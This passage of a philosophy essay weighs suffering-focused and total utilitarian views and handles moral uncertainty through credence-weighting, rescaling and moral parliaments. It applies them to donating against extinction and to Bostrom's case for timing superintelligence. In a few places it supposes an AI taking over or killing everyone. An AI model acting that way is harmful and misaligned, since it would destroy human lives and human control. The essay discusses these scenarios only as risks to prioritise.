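Handfield adds that such reasons can be outweighed, and that they don't grow stronger over time as the reasons against a miserable future do. Nobody has a good way to compare the value of humanity with quantities of suffering, but there is only one humanity, so this value does not obviously increase with the number of future people. It could decide the matter for someone who thinks the future is otherwise roughly neutral, but hardly for someone who expects 10²⁴ bad lives and adds up how bad they are.

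The next table shows which of these reasons each view can include in the value of an outcome.

| View | Happiness that people now alive would miss | Their wish to live and have successors | Suffering in the catastrophe | Value of humanity itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-only | No | Only if they suffer over it | Yes | No |
| Tranquilism, with other values added | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is one of those values |
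| Antifrustrationism | Only if they want it | Yes | Yes, since people want it to stop | Only if people care about it |
| Lexical threshold or fixed ratio | Yes | If wishes are part of welfare | Yes | Can be added |
| Procreation asymmetry | Yes | If wishes are part of welfare | Yes | Can be added, but greedy neutrality may cancel it |

On the lexical threshold view, preventing extreme suffering takes priority over everything else. Each row's view is compatible with a prohibition on killing, because it concerns only how good an outcome is.

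### Accepting the risk for the sake of longer lives

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if we count only existing people, even a high probability of catastrophe from superintelligence is often worth accepting. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die without superintelligence, and it might greatly extend their lives. His models allow for progress in safety research, differences in quality of life and the possibility that extra years matter less as a life gets longer. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

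A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows why the risk can be so high. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have *L* years after a success, launching a superintelligence raises their expected lifespan whenever the probability of catastrophe is below

1 − 40/*L*.

If a success gives everyone 100 years, the limit is 60%. At 1,000 years it is 96%.

The calculation assumes that extra years are good. A supporter of the procreation asymmetry can agree, because the people who would get the years already exist. But she doesn't count the loss of future happy lives, so she may be more willing to risk extinction than a total utilitarian, who does. On the suffering-only view, the extra years are worth nothing and may do harm. Forty years with 0.2 units of suffering each contain 8 units, while a thousand years with 0.02 each contain 20. The technology would benefit people who live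 a thousand years only if it reduced their suffering to below 0.008 units a year.

Antifrustrationists fall somewhere in between. Old age already frustrates most people's wish to go on living, so a success would prevent a frustration that almost everyone would otherwise face. A catastrophe would cause that frustration sooner and also frustrate many wishes that people could have fulfilled in an ordinary lifetime.

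The comparison with surgery is weak in one obvious respect, since a surgeon needs the patient's consent. If a success gives everyone 100 years, a person with 5 years left gains on average at any risk below 95%, but a child with 80 years left gains only if the risk is below 20%. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes it better to move sooner, presumably because those with little time left gain the most, though the child might reasonably object. Olle Häggström, who reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's preface, Bostrom says that he set aside a separate analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that the best timing overall also depends on other considerations.

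Even if only existing people count, the case for speed depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If immediate success would have saved all of them, waiting a year still saves more lives in expectation as long as it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. On the total view, by contrast, Bostrom earlier calculated that a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

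## Setting priorities while unsure which view is right

A donor may still not know which view is right when she has to decide where to give. She might think that the total view is probably correct but that the suffering-only view has a one-in-five chance. On the total view, option A (a slightly better chance of survival) was worth +4.9 × 10⁷ and option B (the same small chance of turning half the bad lives into good ones) was worth +5 × 10⁵. On the suffering-only view, A was worth −5 × 10⁵ and B was worth +2.5 × 10⁵.

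### Multiplying by credence

Someone unsure which theory is right could simply follow the one she is most confident in. *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, a master's thesis by Rozendal (2019), gives an example where this goes wrong. Jenny has 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. The first act open to her is worth 100 on the first theory and −100 on the second, the second act has those values reversed, and the third is worth 99 on both. Her favourite theory recommends the first act, which she thinks has a 49% chance of being horrific, although the third is obviously the sensible choice.

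The usual alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, Jenny multiplies its value on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. Her three acts then score 2, −2 and 99. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that the right rule depends on how much information the theories provide. Some theories only rank options, some also measure how much better one option is than another, and some do so in units comparable with another theory's. Multiplying by credence and adding makes sense only for theories of the last kind.

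Suppose the donor's credence in the suffering-only view is *p* and the rest is in the total view. A is better than B as long as

(1 − *p*) × 4.85 × 10⁷ > *p* × 7.5 × 10⁵,

where the two large numbers are the gaps between A and B on each view. This holds until *p* reaches about 98.5%. At 20%, A is almost 90 times as good as B. If this is the right calculation, the donor can find the suffering-only view very plausible and still give all her money to preventing extinction.

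### Comparing units across theories

The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one view is worth the same as a unit on the other, and it isn't obvious why that would be true. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, illustrate the problem with a population of 4 people at welfare 50 and another of 16 people at welfare 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. Someone with equal credence in both views might conclude that the larger one is better overall. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing anything its supporters believe, and the smaller population would then come out better overall.

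One solution is to use something the two theories agree about as the common unit. The total view and the suffering-only view both count suffering as bad, so it is natural to treat an hour of pain as equally bad on both, which gives the figure of 98.5%. Another solution is to rescale the theories so that each has the same influence on the choice. The donor could set the largest gain or loss on each theory to 1, make the gap between the best and worst options the same on both, or give the values the same variance (a measure of how spread out they are). The options in the next table are A, B, C (sparing 1,000 living people some suffering) and doing nothing.

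| How the donor compares the two views | Credence in the suffering-only view at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| A unit of suffering is equally bad on both | 98.5% |
| Equal gap between best and worst options | 50% |
| Equal variance | 46% |
| Largest gain or loss set to 1 | 40% |

The choice of scale matters more here than fairly large differences in credence. A donor with 60% credence in the suffering-only view should fund A under the scale in the first row and B under the scales in the other rows.

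Rescaling looks fair, but its result can depend on what other options are available, as Greaves and Ord also point out. Suppose the donor learns of another project, worth +5 × 10⁶ on the suffering-only view and +10⁷ on the total view. If she sets the largest stake on each view to 1, B overtakes A only at 87%, instead of 40%, although nothing about A or B has changed. She could avoid this by rescaling over every possible option, but nobody knows how to list those. Gustafsson raises a more general objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that rules that avoid comparing theories' units, including equal variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in.

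It can also be difficult to put different moral views on a common scale. Rozendal considers someone with equal credence in the total view and a view on which bad lives weigh ten times as much as good ones. If suffering is equally bad on both views, happiness is worth a tenth as much on the second view as on the first, and averaging the two gives happiness 0.55 times the weight of suffering. If happiness is equally good on both views, suffering is ten times as bad on the second, and averaging gives happiness only about 0.18 times the weight of suffering, because the view with larger numbers affects the average more.

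In one of Rozendal's examples, a future contains 10²⁴ units of positive welfare and 0.5 × 10²⁴ of negative welfare. If a unit of happiness has 0.55 times the weight of a unit of suffering, this future is slightly better than extinction, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. If the weight is 0.18, it is much worse. If a ratio of 100 replaces the suffering-only view in the donor's case, B overtakes A at 99.5% credence when the shared unit is suffering and at 65% when it is happiness. Two people with the same moral doubts and the same forecasts could give to opposite causes because they chose different shared units.

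Happiness has no value on the suffering-only view, so it can't be the shared unit. I think this makes the 98.5% figure a little more defensible than its rivals. It is still weak support for such a lopsided result, because a supporter of the suffering-only view might say that total utilitarians underestimate how bad suffering is as well as overestimating happiness.

### Views with larger stakes

Greaves and Ord show that in large populations, how we compare units of welfare between moral views may matter less than it seems to. Suppose we can make all eight billion people alive today better off by one unit each, but doing so adds a 0.1% chance that there are no later generations. People who hold that only those who already exist matter would accept. If 10¹² people with an average welfare of 49 units would otherwise follow, the expected loss on the total view is 4.9 × 10¹⁰ units and the gain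 is 8 × 10⁹. If a unit of welfare is worth the same on both views, we should accept only if our credence in the view limited to existing people is above 84%. If 10¹⁵ people would follow, our credence has to be above 99.98%.

Rescaling the views by a fixed amount changes these percentages, but a large enough future always outweighs the rescaling, because the loss on the total view grows with the size of the future while the gain to existing people stays the same. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for the average view and for views on which each extra person adds less value than the last. If the donor also has some credence in critical-level views, one of those may dominate instead. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that some readers will take these results as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness, and they have some sympathy with that reaction.

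None of the views they consider is a suffering-only view. Rozendal shows that this matters, because the total view dominates only by having stakes that grow without limit as the population grows, and the stakes on an additive asymmetric view do too. If the donor's example had 10¹⁵ future people instead of 10¹², A and B would each be worth a thousand times as much on both views, and B would still overtake A at 98.5%. A larger future therefore makes both views more important relative to views limited to existing people, but gives the total view no further advantage over the suffering-only view.

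A lexical threshold view can dominate even the total view. If preventing agony takes priority over any amount of happiness, it has infinite weight compared with happiness in the donor's sum, so any credence above zero in that view settles the choice. Suppose option A adds 10,000 lives in agony in expectation, and B prevents 5,000. Even with a one-in-a-billion credence in a lexical threshold, she should prefer both B and doing nothing to A.

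Rozendal leaves out views that always put suffering first because he finds them implausible, and because they always favour extinction and so are uninteresting rivals to the total view. But an implausible view can still determine the donor's choice, because a very low credence is enough. The donor may also have some credence in the theory Mogensen described, on which deep goods such as autonomy take priority over trivial bads. If a good future contains more deep goods than deep bads, she then has an infinitely weighty reason for A and another against it. She has to compare the two infinities, with even less basis for doing so than for comparing ordinary units.

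She could rescale the lexical view by setting the 10,000 lives in agony to −1 and the 5,000 to +0.5. The lexical view then has no more influence than the suffering-only view, and the switch comes at 40% again. Rescaling seems a more sensible way to treat a view she barely believes, but the view's supporters would say it removes exactly what they believe about agony.

The procreation asymmetry raises a different problem because it gave A no determinate value, leaving her nothing to multiply by her credence in that view. Greaves and Ord set aside theories with such gaps, and there is no agreed method for including them.

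### A parliament of theories

Another approach is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the donor's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the donor follows the result. Each delegate judges the options by their own theory, so nobody has to compare units of value across theories.

Suppose there are 60 delegates for the total view and 40 for the suffering-only view. If they can't agree, they will draw lots, with a 60% chance of funding A and a 40% chance of funding B. On average, the lottery is worth +2.96 × 10⁷ on the total view and −2 × 10⁵ on the suffering-only view. Now suppose a new option, D, funds AI alignment research with strict precautions against the near misses that Gloor and Tomasik worry about, and is worth +4 × 10⁷ on the total view and +2 × 10⁵ on the suffering-only view. Both groups prefer D to the lottery, so they should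 agree on it. With suffering as the shared unit, maximising expected choiceworthiness would still favour A.

This is a reasonable picture of compromise, and no view can dominate just because it assigns higher stakes. But the result depends on how the delegates settle disagreements. If they decide by majority vote instead of by lot, the 60 delegates can choose A and have no reason to bargain. The donor has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of scale did.

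### Ignorance about the future as well as about values

So far the donor has known what the future would be like and been unsure only how to value it. In a March 2025 preprint that was not peer reviewed, Kruus considers someone who counts happiness and suffering equally but can't tell which will be greater. He points out that in Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political forecasts for five years ahead were little better than chance. Estimates of the value of the future extend a million years ahead or more.

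One argument is that if we have no information about whether the distant future will be good or bad, we should consider the two equally likely, so its expected value is zero. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone then saves about 4 × 10¹¹ years of life, all belonging to people who already exist, instead of 10¹⁶. On one model of the risk, the cost per year of life saved rises from between $31 and $1,600 to between $7,900 and $395,000, far more than the roughly $100 it costs the best health charities.

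Kruus doesn't claim that we are definitely this ignorant. He calculates that with a 50.1% probability of a good outcome, most of the pandemic estimates beat the health charities again. That figure looks too low. The costs in his table correspond to about 3 × 10¹⁵ net years of life saved. If he spreads the probability evenly over futures from wholly good to wholly bad, as he says he does, a good outcome needs a probability of about 81% to give that many. A threshold as low as 50.1% is realistic only for a much larger future. For example, according to his other table, if there are 10¹⁸ lives to come, a probability of 50.01% is enough for the future to be worth 10¹⁴ good lives.

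He also considers the objection that human lives are seldom worse than nothing. He answers that this may not hold for animals or digital minds. People may also be wrong about their own lives. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes a pilot study by Thomas Metzinger in which students received phone alerts at random times and said whether they would relive the moment just before. On average, they would not have relived 72% of these moments. Metzinger admits that the data are too limited to count as significant, and a moment that isn't worth reliving may only be dull.

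The donor's moral doubts matter far more if she is also unsure what the future will be like. Before, A was better than doing nothing unless her credence in the suffering-only view was above about 99%. Suppose she now thinks the future in the example and its mirror image, where 99% of lives are bad, are equally likely. On the total view, the good and bad futures cancel out, and A is worth only the 2 × 10⁵ units that it saves for existing people. On the suffering-only view, the two futures contain an average of 25 units of suffering per life, so A does 2.5 × 10⁷ units of harm. With suffering as the shared unit, A is now harmful overall if her credence in the suffering-only view is above about 0.8%.

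Few people should be that evenly balanced about the future, but the example shows the risk of quoting the 98.5% figure without the forecasts it depends on. Kruus concludes that, under complete ignorance, only risks of astronomical suffering remain astronomically important. He adds that these risks may be harder to reduce than others, which would make the longtermist's case depend even more on tiny probabilities.

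Rozendal thinks we should still act on our best guess, even if new information could easily change it. He is less convinced by the argument that we should prevent extinction now so that our descendants can decide later whether the future is worth having. If the future were bad, this would help only if they were wise enough to see that and powerful enough to change course. But people like that would probably have made the future good in the first place, so leaving the decision to them has little value in the cases where we would need it.

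### Reasons not to work against preventing extinction

Someone who is certain that only suffering matters has no moral uncertainty to restrain her. If she thinks human survival will cause enormous suffering, should she try to stop other people from preventing extinction?

In a Effective Altruism Forum debate excerpted in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), John Salter wrote that the far future seemed bad on average, so reducing extinction risk only multiplied the harm. Another participant asked why he didn't then try to increase the risk. Salter answered that it would be hard to do so without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Michael St Jules pointed out that persuading people not to work on extinction risk breaks no such rule. He is right, so the rule against killing doesn't settle how far someone should oppose this work.

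Cooperation is another reason for her to fund option D. If one donor pays for A and another pays for lobbying that lowers the chance of survival by the same amount, they have spent twice the money and achieved nothing by either's values. If both had funded D, they would have gained 8 × 10⁷ units on the total view and 4 × 10⁵ on the suffering-only view. Rozendal recommends this kind of agreement, which Toby Ord calls moral trade. In his version, each side leaves the disputed cause alone and spends its money on something they both value.

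Total utilitarians would probably not accept that version, because they value A 98 times as much as B. A more realistic bargain is that people who prioritise suffering don't oppose work against extinction, and people who do that work take precautions against the worst outcomes. The precautions may require very little of the second group. The first group is small, and it needs the help of AI researchers and policymakers who mostly want humanity to survive. Gloor thinks other people's goals matter at least for the sake of cooperation, and Vinding's collection includes essays urging altruists to cooperate and to beware of friction over their different values.

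This argument gives someone who counts only suffering a reason not to obstruct work to prevent extinction, but no reason to donate to it. It also has little force when nobody would find out what she did, unless she thinks honesty and cooperation matter for their own sake. The prohibition on killing still applies in that case.

Both groups can support many of the same priorities. Gloor ranks preventing AI near misses and races between developers near the top, and total utilitarians also have strong reasons to prevent both. Rozendal mentions promoting peace, improving how institutions make decisions and reducing the risk of totalitarian rule. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, he notes that work on nuclear war and pandemics also prevents smaller disasters, which he thinks could leave the world less cooperative or more authoritarian.

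Suppose that for every extinction such work prevents, it also prevents 100 disruptions, each of which would have added 0.15 units of suffering to the future. If the future would contain 10 units without those disruptions, preventing extinction adds 10 units but preventing the disruptions removes 15, so the work is worth doing on the suffering-only view. If the work prevented only 10 disruptions for each extinction, it would still add 10 units but remove only 1.5, and so do harm overall. Rozendal doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Research on this could be useful, since the answer might remove a disagreement.

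Extending moral concern to more kinds of beings may not be a project that the different views can share. Anthis favours it, but Vinding has written an essay titled "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering". People who care about animals, for instance, might be more inclined to spread wildlife to other planets.

### How longtermists' priorities have changed

Tremlett's thread comes from Existential Choices Debate Week, held in March 2025. Forum users voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "At the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two.

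The wording caused trouble because "our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth. If an AI killed everyone and then settled the galaxy, this might not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore thought that most work on AI risk was about the value of futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable, but Cotton-Barratt objected that people would disagree about which AI systems met that description.

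Many of the arguments had nothing to do with asymmetric values. Several voters thought improving the future was more important than securing it, but much harder. Others replied that almost everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, whereas few people are thinking about how to make a world with advanced AI worth living in. Tremlett was reluctant to shape the future beyond making sure it exists, because people a century ago might have chosen things that now seem bad.

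Some votes depended on asymmetric values. Kenneth Diao, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism and antifrustrationism, thought preventing suffering generally mattered more than creating value. He also suspected that rich and influential people give more attention to extinction risk than to the risk of astronomical suffering. St Jules didn't think it valuable to ensure that future beings exist for their own sake. He thought preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die. He would prioritise the beings whose welfare could be at stake if we survive, because there could be an astronomical number of them.

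Later in 2025, William MacAskill published the essay series *Better Futures*, which argues that longtermists should pay more attention to how good the future will be if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, would on average achieve 20% of the value it could. Removing all risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future from 16% of the best possible to 20%. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, an improvement 16 times as large. A total utilitarian can accept this calculation, but whether it should change what she funds depends on how easy each improvement is.

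By 2026, longtermists were discussing why so many of them now worked on dangers that would probably leave humanity alive, such as a small group using AI to seize permanent power. Their reasons were mostly factual, and none required thinking that suffering counts for more than happiness. Some thought that AI systems understood human wishes better than they had feared, so a takeover by an AI with alien goals looked less likely. Others pointed to the state of American politics, or to the possibility that an AI takeover would leave some humans alive and would not stop civilisation from spreading into space. Sceptics replied that affecting anything over very long periods is still very hard, and that extinction is one of the few events whose effects we can expect to last.

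Asymmetric values, by contrast, have been central to suffering-focused organisations from the start. In 2019, Rozendal described the Foundational Research Institute, since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, as a suffering-focused group working out how to affect the future, mainly by reducing s-risks. That concern led to its research agenda on conflict between AI systems, described earlier. The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes work on suffering-focused ethics, including Vinding's. One participant in the debate week valued both groups but noted that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had been stressing how uncertain it is that anyone can improve the long-term future.

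A total utilitarian persuaded by *Better Futures* and someone who counts only suffering may now want to hire many of the same people, for instance to work on preventing a permanent dictatorship. They would disagree about a project with a one-in-a-million chance of raising the 99% of lives that are good in the donor's example from +50 to +60. This project is worth about 20 times as much as option B on the total view, but nothing on the suffering-only view.
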